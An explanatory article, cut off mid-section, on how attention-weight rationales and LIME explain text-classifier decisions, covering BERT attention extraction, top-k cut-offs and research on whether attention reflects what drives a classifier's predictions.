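# Explaining a text classifier's decision with its top attention weights or with LIME: how each method works and what it can show

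## Rationales, attention and what it means to explain a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the network made a particular decision. A common remedy is to offer a few words from the input as the reason. Researchers call these words a rationale. One way to find them is to pick the words that the network's attention mechanism weights most heavily, often the top five. Another is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which deletes words at random, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Both methods give the user a short list of words, but whether that list explains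 the decision depends on how the classifier reached it.

These smaller classifiers are still useful alongside large language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for engineers, treats them as one of the current options for quick, bounded decisions such as flagging spam or checking that a text is safe to display. Roitman puts the response time of specialised models at 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model, though the gap varies with hardware and model size.

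### From tokens to class probabilities

In an invented example, a classifier with two classes, positive and negative, receives this sentence from a film review, "the plot was dull and the acting was not good". The software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. All ten words here are common, so we can count each as one token. The classifier replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers), transforms the vectors, and produces one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. In this example, the output is 0.95 for negative and 0.05 for positive. An explanation of this decision has to show what in the ten tokens produced the 0.95.

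A human reader would point to "dull" and "not good". A classifier that scored each word separately and added up the scores would have trouble with "not good", because "good" alone is evidence for the opposite class. The usual architectures therefore combine words before classifying the text, which makes them accurate but also hard to explain one word at a time.

### A recurrent network with one attention layer

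A recurrent network works through the sentence token by token and carries a running summary along. Classifiers usually have two such passes, one from each end, and the two summaries at position i together form a vector hᵢ. An attention layer then decides how much each hᵢ counts. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, used attention twice, over the words of a sentence and then over the sentences of a document; simpler versions have a single layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, write the calculation as follows:

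uᵢ = tanh(W hᵢ + b)

αᵢ = exp(uᵢ · c) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · c)

The matrix W, the vector b and the "context vector" c are parameters fixed by training, whereas the network computes the attention weights αᵢ anew for each text. The second line is a softmax, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer multiplies each hᵢ by its weight and sums the results into one vector for the whole text. The remaining layers compute the class probabilities from this vector.

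As a made-up example, suppose the product uᵢ · c is 2.0 for "dull", 1.5 for "good", 1.0 for "not", 0.8 for "acting", 0.5 for "plot" and 0 for the five remaining words. The exponentials sum to about 23.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives attention weights of 0.31 for "dull", 0.19 for "good", 0.12 for "not", 0.09 for "acting", 0.07 for "plot" and 0.04 for each of the others.

The 0.19 is the weight on the vector at the tenth position, which can contain information about more than the word "good". The forward pass processes the earlier words, including "not", before it reaches that position, so the vector may represent "not good" or a verdict on the whole sentence. The vector for "not" likewise contains some information about "good", because the backward pass processes "good" first. An attention weight belongs to a single word only if the model has no recurrent part, as in some variants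 that Serrano and Smith trained for comparison.

### BERT-type transformers

The other common architecture is the transformer, and the best-known transformer for classification is BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers). Each layer of a transformer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens at once, rather than keeping a running summary, and does so in several parallel units called heads. A head derives three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. For each token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, divides the results by the square root of the number of entries in the query, and applies softmax to get a row of attention weights that add up to 1. The head's output for that token is the sum of all the tokens' values, each multiplied by its attention weight. For all tokens together, the output is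 softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the matrices Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a query.

BERT puts a special classification token, which corresponds to no word, at the start of every input. According to *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, this token's vector after the last layer summarizes the text, and one added output layer turns it into class scores. Fine-tuning on labelled examples then adjusts the whole network to the task.

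The base model in *BERT* has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads; the large model has 24 layers of 16. The example sentence has 12 tokens, counting the classification token in front and the separator token at the end, so each head produces a 12-by-12 table of weights. A single pass of the base model over the sentence therefore produces 20,736 attention weights, whereas the recurrent classifier produced ten. To get a single attention weight for "dull" from BERT, somebody has to choose a layer, a head and a row of the table, or a way of averaging over them.

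The mixing also goes further than in the recurrent network, since every layer blends vectors that the previous layer has already blended. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) passed 21,723 tokens through BERT's base model and computed how strongly each vector at each layer responds to a small change in each input token. The input token at the vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the response after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the original one at 30% of positions. Most of the contribution from other tokens came from those nearby.

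Using a simple linear transformation and a search for the closest match, Brunner and colleagues could still tell 93% of the time which input token a last-layer vector had started as. The vector for "good" would thus remain recognisable even though most of its content came from elsewhere. The exact percentages deserve some caution because they rest on gradients, which describe only small changes, and on BERT before any fine-tuning. A particular film-review classifier may well have different percentages, but the mixing is part of the architecture.

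### Rationales, human and extracted

Rationales were originally human annotations. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight words and phrases in film reviews that gave reasons to see the film or not to see it. Annotators were to highlight enough to be convincing but did not need to mark everything. One annotator marked 1,800 reviews, averaging 8.55 highlights per review.

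Zaidan and colleagues used the highlights to train a better classifier rather than to explain its decisions. They made copies of each training review, each with a highlighted passage removed, and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. Accuracy on held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, so the highlights did carry information about the class. But annotators often chose different passages. Four annotators averaged between 5 and 11 highlights per review, and about 40% to 80% of one annotator's highlights overlapped with at least one of another's, depending on the pair. In four cases, a passage that one annotator had marked as praise at least partly overlapped with one that another had marked as evidence that the review was negative.

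Later work extended the word to machine output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, uses "rationale" for any snippet that supports an output, whether a person or a method picked it. This usage is convenient but slightly misleading, because the two kinds of rationale explain different things. A person marks "dull" in the running example to show why they would call the review negative. If a method extracts "dull", the word is supposed to have influenced the classifier, but the classifier may have reached the same answer in another way.

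### Post-hoc explanation and the black box

An explanation is post hoc if someone produces it after training and leaves the classifier unchanged. Selecting words by attention weight and running LIME both qualify, unlike designs in which the classifier must first select its evidence and then decide from that alone. The two methods require different information about the classifier. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, treats the classifier as a black box, a model that one can query for outputs but whose workings are hidden or too complex to be useful to a reader. LIME normally uses the probability of a class for each altered text but can work with only a yes or no, so an outsider can run it on a classifier behind a company's web interface.

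Selection by attention weight requires a network that has attention. It also requires access to the network's internals, so it does not treat the classifier as a full black box. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) extracted rationales from several kinds of classifier in *HateXplain*, a benchmark of about 20,000 social-media posts with human highlights. Two of the classifiers had no attention layer, so of the two methods, only LIME could be used on them.

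LIME doesn't use a model's internals, which helps when comparing different kinds of models. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave the sentence "This is not bad." to two sentiment classifiers, one a simple statistical model over single words and the other a recurrent network over sentence vectors. LIME explained both with the same kind of bar chart, with one weight per word. For the recurrent network, "not" and "bad" each counted as evidence for a positive review, because only the pair produces that prediction. The chart cannot show that the two words work as a pair. A reader who knows English infers this, and would do the same on finding "not" and "good" in a rationale for the running example sentence.

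### Faithfulness and plausibility

Readers add much of their own interpretation to highlighted words, so the literature distinguishes two qualities of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

A rationale that convinces readers may not show what the classifier relied on. Suppose the word "plot" in the running sentence happened to occur mostly in unfavourable reviews in the training data, and the classifier came to depend on it. The accurate rationale would then be "plot", although readers would take it for a mistake and find "dull, not, good" more convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a real classifier with a similar defect, which separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with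 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one decision featured "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A method designed to produce convincing explanations would have highlighted religious vocabulary and hidden the fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasons. They also warn against testing faithfulness by asking whether explanations help people. A system could highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and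 would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the classifier's reasons. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already knew how the model works would not need the explanation. A sequel, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

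As Serrano and Smith point out, an explanation can be faithful even when the classifier is wrong, provided it reports the factors that actually led to the error. Such explanations are the most useful kind for someone looking for faults.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. They give no formula for what counts as enough. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two practical measures. Comprehensiveness tracks the predicted class's probability when the rationale is deleted, and sufficiency tracks it when only the rationale remains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses the definitions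 and the graded view of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper.

This distinction is easy to overlook in practice. *An Explainable DistilBERT–BiLSTM–Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (Zia and Malik, 2026) describes a classifier in which DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, produces token vectors, a bidirectional LSTM processes them, and an attention layer weights the result. Although the attention weights were available, Zia and Malik used LIME to explain the classifier's decisions. In one tweet, which the classifier labelled hateful with a probability of 0.64, LIME highlighted an insult and gave almost no weight to the grammatical words around it. From a few such cases, Zia and Malik conclude that the classifier distinguishes harmful intent from general context, in line with human intuition about language.

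The highlighted words match what a human reader would pick, so the explanations are plausible. But they don't support the claim about intent, because a classifier that responded to the insult wherever it occurred would produce the same highlights. Mathew and colleagues note that some such words are common in rap lyrics and in everyday talk within the communities they otherwise demean. Zia and Malik also do not report how closely LIME's simple model matched their classifier on the posts they chose.

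## Extracting the five words with the highest attention weights

Selecting words by attention weight takes only one run of the classifier, because the network computes the weights anyway on the way to its decision. Most of the work lies in reducing thousands of weights to a few words. For a BERT-type classifier, the steps are as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the text and store the attention weights.
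2. Choose which row of each attention table to read, usually the classification token's.
3. Combine the layers and heads into one weight per token.
4. Drop the special tokens and, usually, the punctuation.
5. Merge word pieces into whole words.
6. Rank the words and keep the top k.

A recurrent network with a single attention layer already has one weight per token, so steps 2 and 3 fall away.

Before extracting the weights, the user must turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, or the weights will change from run to run. If the model uses a fast implementation of attention that never stores the full table of weights, the user also has to switch to a slower one.

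### Choosing a row, a layer and a way to combine heads

BERT classifies from the classification token's final vector, so the natural weights to use are those in that token's row of the last layer's tables, which go into this vector. Mathew and colleagues used this row for *HateXplain*. They do not specify in the paper or the notes accompanying their code how they combined the layer's 12 heads, so anyone repeating the procedure has to trace the method through the code or choose their own.

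One can also read the column, which contains the weight that each token gives to the classification token. In the last layer, these weights cannot affect the decision, because they only help to build the other tokens' final vectors, which the output layer does not use. They can still match human highlights well. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trained a small network to predict human highlights from BERT's last-layer weights and measured the match with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and extra words. On *HateXplain*, the network scored 0.503 from the column alone and 0.484 from the row alone.

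*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that train attention to follow human highlights. Most of the studies used the classification token, but they differed in which layers and heads they used. Some used every layer and head, some used a fraction of the heads in each layer, and others used only the last layer.

The last layer feeds directly into the decision, which is a reason to use its weights, but the mixing described earlier has gone furthest by then. In the first layer, the weights apply to vectors that still belong to single tokens, although eleven more layers of processing follow. *(Psycho-)Linguistic Features Meet Transformer Models for Improved Explainable and Controllable Text Simplification* (2022) describes a system that uses the first layer to highlight difficult words.

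Averaging over all the layers avoids having to choose one, but treats them as equally important. Another method, attention rollout, multiplies the layers' tables together to trace how information passes from one layer to the next. The choice of method can matter a great deal. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, Mihaila obtained an F1 of 0.327 by averaging the last layer's heads and 0.133 with rollout, below the 0.258 for marking words at random. On two other datasets, the two methods scored nearly the same. These figures measure agreement with people, so they do not show which method is more faithful.

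The two most common ways to combine attention weights across heads are to take their average or their maximum, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024). These can rank the same words differently. Suppose one of 12 heads gives "not" a weight of 0.60 and the other eleven give it 0.02, while every head gives "dull" 0.15. The average ranks "dull" first, with 0.15 against 0.07, while the maximum ranks "not" first, with 0.60 against 0.15. Averaging favours words that many heads weight moderately, and it can hide a high weight from a single specialised head. With the maximum, one head can put a word on the list even if that head does nothing useful for the task. Using only one head carries the same risk and also requires choosing which head to use.

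### Letting a faithfulness score choose

*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) uses a search to choose how to combine attention weights. The method can average the heads, multiply them or use a single head, and it has the same options for layers. It can then reduce the resulting table to one weight per token in four ways, including using the row or the column. BERT's base model has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 combinations. The method scores all of them on each text and keeps the best.

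To calculate the score, the method replaces one token at a time with BERT's placeholder for unknown words and records the fall in the predicted class's probability. It divides each fall by the token's rank in the candidate list and averages the results:

score = (1/S) Σᵢ (p − p₋ᵢ) / rᵢ

Here S is the number of tokens, p is the original probability, p₋ᵢ is the probability without token i, and rᵢ is the token's rank. If replacing "dull" lowers the probability by 0.30 and replacing "acting" lowers it by 0.06, ranking "dull" first and "acting" second gives 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33 from the two words. The reverse order gives 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21. A list therefore scores well if the words whose replacement lowers the probability most are at the top.

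Mylonas and colleagues compared the search with the most common default, which averages over heads and layers and uses the classification token's row. The search raised BERT's score from 0.455 to 0.528 on *HateXplain* posts, and from 0.246 to 0.636 on e-SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Some improvement was bound to occur, because the default is one of the 784 candidates and the search selects the best candidate by the same score. Agreement with human highlights is a more independent check, although it measures plausibility, and the results were mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement rose from 0.366 to 0.369 on *HateXplain* and from 0.411 to 0.500 on e-SNLI, but fell from 0.554 to 0.511 on abstracts about cancer.

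The method also has a more basic weakness. Attention weights are all positive, so the falls in the formula are the same for every combination and only the ranks differ. The best ranking sorts the tokens by their falls, as a deletion test does, and the search returns the attention pattern that comes closest to it. Anyone who has made all the replacements already has this ranking and does not need attention to find it.

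The search is also slow on long texts. It took about 3 seconds per *HateXplain* post and 132 seconds per film review, whereas extraction with a fixed combination took well under a millisecond per post. Mylonas and colleagues also describe a faster version, which finds one combination for a whole batch of texts and reuses it. This version scored 0.465 on *HateXplain*.

Their results give some reason to doubt the default. When they used human highlights to find the best combination for each text, averaging over layers was best in 36% of cases, averaging over heads in 27%, and using the classification token's row in 43%. Each was best more often than any other option in its category, but in less than half of cases.

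### From tokens to a ranked list of words

Special tokens would often top the ranking if they were not removed. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), which analyses BERT's base model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, reports that the classification token, the separator, full stops and commas often receive more than half of a head's attention. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), the classification token in the output layer gives most weight to the separator on most of the tasks tested, and to punctuation on the others.

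A rationale that consists of a separator and two commas is useless to a reader, so people remove such tokens. However, *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, cautions against drawing conclusions from the words alone if attention to special tokens matters for the prediction. These tokens' vectors can contain information about the whole text, and a list of words doesn't show how much the decision depended on them.

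Punctuation can also be the real reason for a decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered film reviews so that sentences ended with exclamation marks in favourable reviews and question marks in unfavourable ones. A classifier trained on such reviews can learn the marks instead of the opinions, and a rationale without punctuation would hide this fault. Leaving punctuation in is safer when looking for errors in a classifier, even if it makes the list harder to read.

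The running sentence has no punctuation, but BERT adds the two special tokens. Suppose that, after averaging the heads of the last layer, the classification token gives 0.40 to the separator and 0.10 to itself. The ten words share the remaining 0.50, with 0.15 for "dull" and 0.12 for "good". Dropping the special tokens and dividing by 0.50 makes the words' weights add up to 1 again:

| the | plot | was | dull | and | the | acting | was | not | good |
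|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The top five words are "dull", "good", "acting", "plot" and "not". Together they receive 0.84 of the weight on words, but only 0.42 of the weight in the original row. Rescaling does not change the ranking, but it makes the five words look more dominant than they were.

The tokenizer splits words rarer than the ten here into pieces, and the pieces of one word can take up several places in a ranking. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) gives an example that uses a scoring method other than attention. The six top tokens for a film review include both "def" and "tly", the two pieces of "deftly". Merging the pieces prevents this, but the ranking then depends partly on how their scores are combined.

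*Logion* (2023), a project that applies BERT to ancient Greek texts, adds up the attention weights of a word's pieces. This keeps the total at 1 but favours words that the software cuts into many pieces. The text-simplification system mentioned above averages the weights instead. This removes that advantage but penalises a word if only one of its pieces has a high weight. Taking the maximum gives the word the weight of its highest-weighted piece. If the software had cut "acting" into "act" with 0.07 and "ing" with 0.05, the sum would keep the word in third place with 0.12. The maximum and the average would both put it fifth, behind "plot" and "not".

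The usual procedure ranks each occurrence of a repeated word separately, so the two instances of "was" have weights of 0.04 and 0.05. Adding them together instead would give "was" a weight of 0.09 and push "not" out of the top five.

### Where the number five comes from

The number five comes from a convention for scoring rationales, not from a finding about how many words a classifier uses. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are calculated on a set of tokens, so DeYoung and colleagues selected the k highest-scoring tokens, setting k for each dataset to the average length of its human rationales. This gives every extraction method the same number of tokens, roughly as many as people would use. Mathew and colleagues followed the same rule and kept the top five, because their annotators highlighted an average of 5.48 tokens in offensive posts and 5.47 in hateful ones. Posts in the whole dataset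 averaged 23.42 tokens.

The rule is not very precise. Mihaila applied it to the same dataset and got 9. Counting word pieces or pooling several annotators' highlights would raise the figure, but the paper does not explain the difference. The result also depends on the instructions given to annotators. In the film reviews that DeYoung and colleagues used for validation, the original annotators had looser instructions and highlighted 7.45% of the text. New annotators who marked all the evidence in a subset of reviews highlighted 19.1%.

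Five words are also a much larger share of a short post than of a long article. The table combines figures from Mathew and colleagues and DeYoung and colleagues. For the datasets in *ERASER*, the third column is the average number of highlighted passages per training example multiplied by their average length.

| Dataset | Average text length (tokens) | Highlighted tokens | Share covered by five tokens |
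|---|---|---|---|
| *HateXplain*, social-media posts | 23 | 5.5 | 21% |
| CoS-E, common-sense questions | 28 | 7 | 18% |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension | 303 | 50 | 1.7% |
| Film reviews | 774 | 67 | 0.6% |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions on Wikipedia articles | 3,583 | 110 | 0.1% |
| Evidence Inference, clinical trial reports | 4,761 | 51 | 0.1% |

Selecting the top five words from a four-word post returns the whole post, which explains nothing. In the running example sentence, five words are half the text. In an average film review, they are fewer than the 7.7 tokens in an average single highlighted passage. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so if the user truncates a longer text, nothing after the cut can appear in the rationale.

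Setting k too high can make a comparison between methods almost meaningless. Mihaila used the average-length rule to set k = 15 for CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics, most of which have fewer than 15 words. Any method therefore returns most or all of a typical sentence, which probably explains why twelve quite different explanation methods all scored between 0.323 and 0.356, below the 0.387 for random marking. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) describes how a high k brings in unimportant tokens and artificially raises the agreement between methods, while a low k leaves important tokens out.

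### Other ways to set the cut-off

One alternative is to keep a fixed share of the text. A 20% cut-off keeps "dull" and "good" from the running sentence, and a 10% cut-off keeps only "dull". This works better than a fixed number for very short texts, but it assumes that the evidence grows in proportion to the length, and the table suggests that it doesn't. Clinical trial reports are about 200 times as long as *HateXplain* posts but have only about nine times as many highlighted tokens. A 10% rule would select 476 tokens from an average report, whereas people marked 51. DeYoung and colleagues avoid relying on one value by also averaging their deletion scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The average is useful for comparing methods, but someone who needs a single rationale to show a user still has to pick a cut-off.

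A threshold keeps every word whose weight exceeds a set value, so the number of words can vary. In the running sentence, a threshold of 0.05 keeps the same five words as before, while 0.20 keeps only "dull" and "good". Because the weights add up to 1, their average falls as the text gets longer. In a text of 500 words, the average is 0.002, and a threshold of 0.05 may keep no words. Using the text's average weight as the threshold corrects for length. In the running sentence, that average is 0.10, which keeps "dull", "good" and "acting" but narrowly excludes "plot".

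Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, compared top-k selection, with k from 3 to 25, against thresholds from 0.001 to 0.5. They used classifiers whose attention they had trained to follow human highlights. On HateXplain, thresholds matched the highlights slightly better, with an F1 of 0.60 against 0.58. On BullySent, a set of posts that mix Hindi and English, top-k selection scored higher, with 0.21 against 0.17, so neither rule is clearly better on this evidence.

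*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) introduced a method that chooses k by finding peaks in the scores. In a later version, from *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, a token is a peak if its score is higher than those of both neighbours and above the text's average. In the 2023 experiments, the original method matched human highlights about as well as setting k to the average length of human highlights did, so it is an option when nobody has highlighted the data.

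The running sentence has three such peaks: "dull", "acting" and "good". The method treats neighbouring high scores as one signal, so it omits "not", which stands next to the higher-weighted "good". The result is shorter but misleading, since "good" now appears without the word that reverses it. The 2023 paper acknowledges that isolated peaks may not capture how people group words into phrases.

### Weights without a sign

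Even with "not" on the list, the attention weights don't show which class "good" supports. Every weight is positive, and so are the averages and maximums. With a weight of 0.24, "good" could be supporting the negative verdict as part of "not good", pulling towards the positive class, or having almost no effect on the result. Finding out whether high weights go with large effects at all requires experiments. The classifier also computes only one set of weights per text, so a user who asked why the review got 0.05 for positive would receive the same five words as one who asked why it got 0.95 for negative.

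The five words can be easier to understand when a program highlights them in the text than when it lists them by weight. Highlighting shows "not" and "good" side by side, so they read as a phrase, whereas the list puts "good" second and "not" fifth.

Mylonas and colleagues tried to get both positive and negative values by skipping the softmax and using the raw scores. With the default combination, this came last among the ten methods and variants they compared on BERT, partly because many of the explanations contained only negative numbers. The signs are also hard to trust because adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of −1, −2 and −3. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the others in its row, and a negative score does not mean that the word counts against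 the predicted class.

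## Checking whether attention weights reflect the classifier's decision

If "dull" has the highest attention weight in the running example, it should affect the classifier's decision more than "plot" or "acting" does. Researchers have checked this expectation in several ways since 2019, and anyone with access to a classifier's internals can repeat most of the checks. Some checks compare the attention ranking with another ranking of the same words, while others test whether changing the weights changes the prediction. Researchers first debated the question for recurrent networks and later ran tests on transformers such as BERT.

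### Comparing attention with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

Jain and Wallace used two other measures of a word's importance. Leave-one-out importance is how much deleting the word changes the classifier's output. Gradient importance is how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word's input. They treated the attention weights as fixed when calculating the gradient, so it covers only the word's effect through the vectors that the attention layer sums.

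To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. It takes every possible pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where n is the number of words, C is the number of pairs in the same order and D is the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

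In the running example, BERT's attention weights rank the top five words as "dull", "good", "acting", "plot", "not". Suppose that deleting these words one at a time gives the order "dull", "not", "good", "acting", "plot". The two rankings agree on the order of seven of the ten word pairs and disagree on three, all of which involve "not", so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

That is a typical value for the recurrent networks that Jain and Wallace tested. The table gives their averages over the test texts, or the lowest and highest averages where these differed between predicted classes (for bAbI, between the three tasks). The last column is for a simpler network, which computes each word's vector from that word alone.

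| Dataset | Recurrent: gradient | Recurrent: leave-one-out | Single-word vectors: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News, world or business | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
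| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN, questions on news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, questions on short stories | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

These figures don't directly show whether a five-word list is right, because τ counts every pair of words equally. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and therefore 15,931 pairs, of which only 880 include a word from the top five. The other pairs compare words outside the list, so τ could be low even if the top five were right.

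Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words may add noise, but give two reasons to doubt that noise explains the low correlations. First, gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agree better with each other than with attention, although the same noise should affect them. Second, correlations are much higher in the network with single-word vectors. The agreement with gradients there is partly a result of the network's design, because once the attention weights are fixed, each word's gradient is proportional to its weight. But leave-one-out scores also agree much better with attention in that network than in the recurrent one.

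In a student replication, *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, Neely and Schouten (2020) looked at the top words separately. They trained recurrent networks on SST and IMDB with a variant of attention that can set weights to exactly zero, and compared rankings over the words with non-zero weights. The average τ was between 0.72 and 0.91 with the attention formula that Jain and Wallace mainly used, but only 0.01 to 0.26 on SST with the dot-product formula that transformers use. These results are a reason to test the top words of one's own classifier, but they come from only two datasets and are too uneven to support strong conclusions.

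Gradients and deletions are also imperfect standards, as Jain and Wallace point out. Deleting "dull" from the running example leaves "not good", which may be enough to keep the review negative. Leave-one-out would then give "dull" a low score even if the classifier had used it. Still, attention agreed poorly with two quite different measures, so the disagreement is less likely to be due to flaws in the measures.

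### Giving the classifier different weights

The second check changes only the attention weights and keeps the words and their vectors fixed. Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's weights randomly among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts, the change was small even though one word originally had a very high weight. They then searched for weights for each text that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the classifier's output probabilities by no more than 0.01.

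In one unfavourable film review, the original attention weights made "waste" look like the main reason for the verdict. Shuffling them changed the output by a median of only 0.006. A search for alternative weights found a set that emphasised "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace conclude that highlighting the words with high weights is misleading, since "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible.

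Attention weights mattered more on the diabetes records. When the classifier predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are very strong evidence for diabetes, and that the output changes sharply when those words get too little weight. How much the weights matter therefore depends on the task and even on the class.

### Setting the highest weights to zero

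Serrano and Smith set a lower standard. They asked only whether attention identifies the important vectors among those entering the attention layer, not whether it identifies the important words in the text. To test this, they set a vector's weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1. In the running example's recurrent network, removing the 0.31 on "dull" means dividing the other weights by 0.69, which raises "good" from 0.19 to 0.28. Without the rescaling, the summed vector would shrink in a way that never occurred during training.

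The experiments sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible classes. The first results come from networks with two levels of attention, the second of which weights whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two sentences tended to have similar weights, so the ranking had some meaning.

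But the effects were often tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In 84.2% to 89.6% of test cases, depending on the dataset, removing either the top sentence or a random one left the predicted class unchanged. In only 7.6% to 12.2% of cases, the class changed when the top sentence was removed but not when the random one was. Repetition may be part of the reason, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences. A sentence may therefore be relevant even if removing it doesn't change the prediction.

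To allow for repetition, Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared attention with a random order and with a gradient ranking, which sorts the items by how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each attention weight. Attention often took fewer removals than the random order. But in ten of the 16 models that mixed context into their vectors, the gradient ranking took fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts for which the gradient ranking took fewer removals outnumbered those for which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

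Serrano and Smith's result for recurrent networks with a single attention layer over all the words is the most relevant to a five-word list. The texts often had hundreds of tokens, and Serrano and Smith frequently had to remove a large share of them before the class changed, so removing five words would often not have changed it. They point out that even the smallest set whose removal changes the class is of little use as an explanation if it contains hundreds of words.

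### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments that gave a trained classifier different attention weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection is that Jain and Wallace separated the attention weights from the network that computes them. A network learns its attention layer together with its other layers, and the layers depend on each other. Someone who can choose new weights for each text can easily reproduce the prediction, because a two-class classifier outputs a single number and an average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust. Finding such weights doesn't show that any trained network would produce them. Neely and Schouten note that the same objection applies to Serrano and Smith, who also changed the weights after training.

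Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to the conclusion, arguing that attention can offer a valid explanation even if others exist. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what "explanation" means. If it means a plausible account of the decision, other explanations are not a problem, and the right test is to ask people whether they find it plausible. If it means an account of which words were responsible, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternatives are a problem. They write that studying attention does not reveal how a model's inputs lead to its outputs when the model can produce the same prediction with very different weights.

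They propose four tests, which they ran on recurrent networks with two classes.

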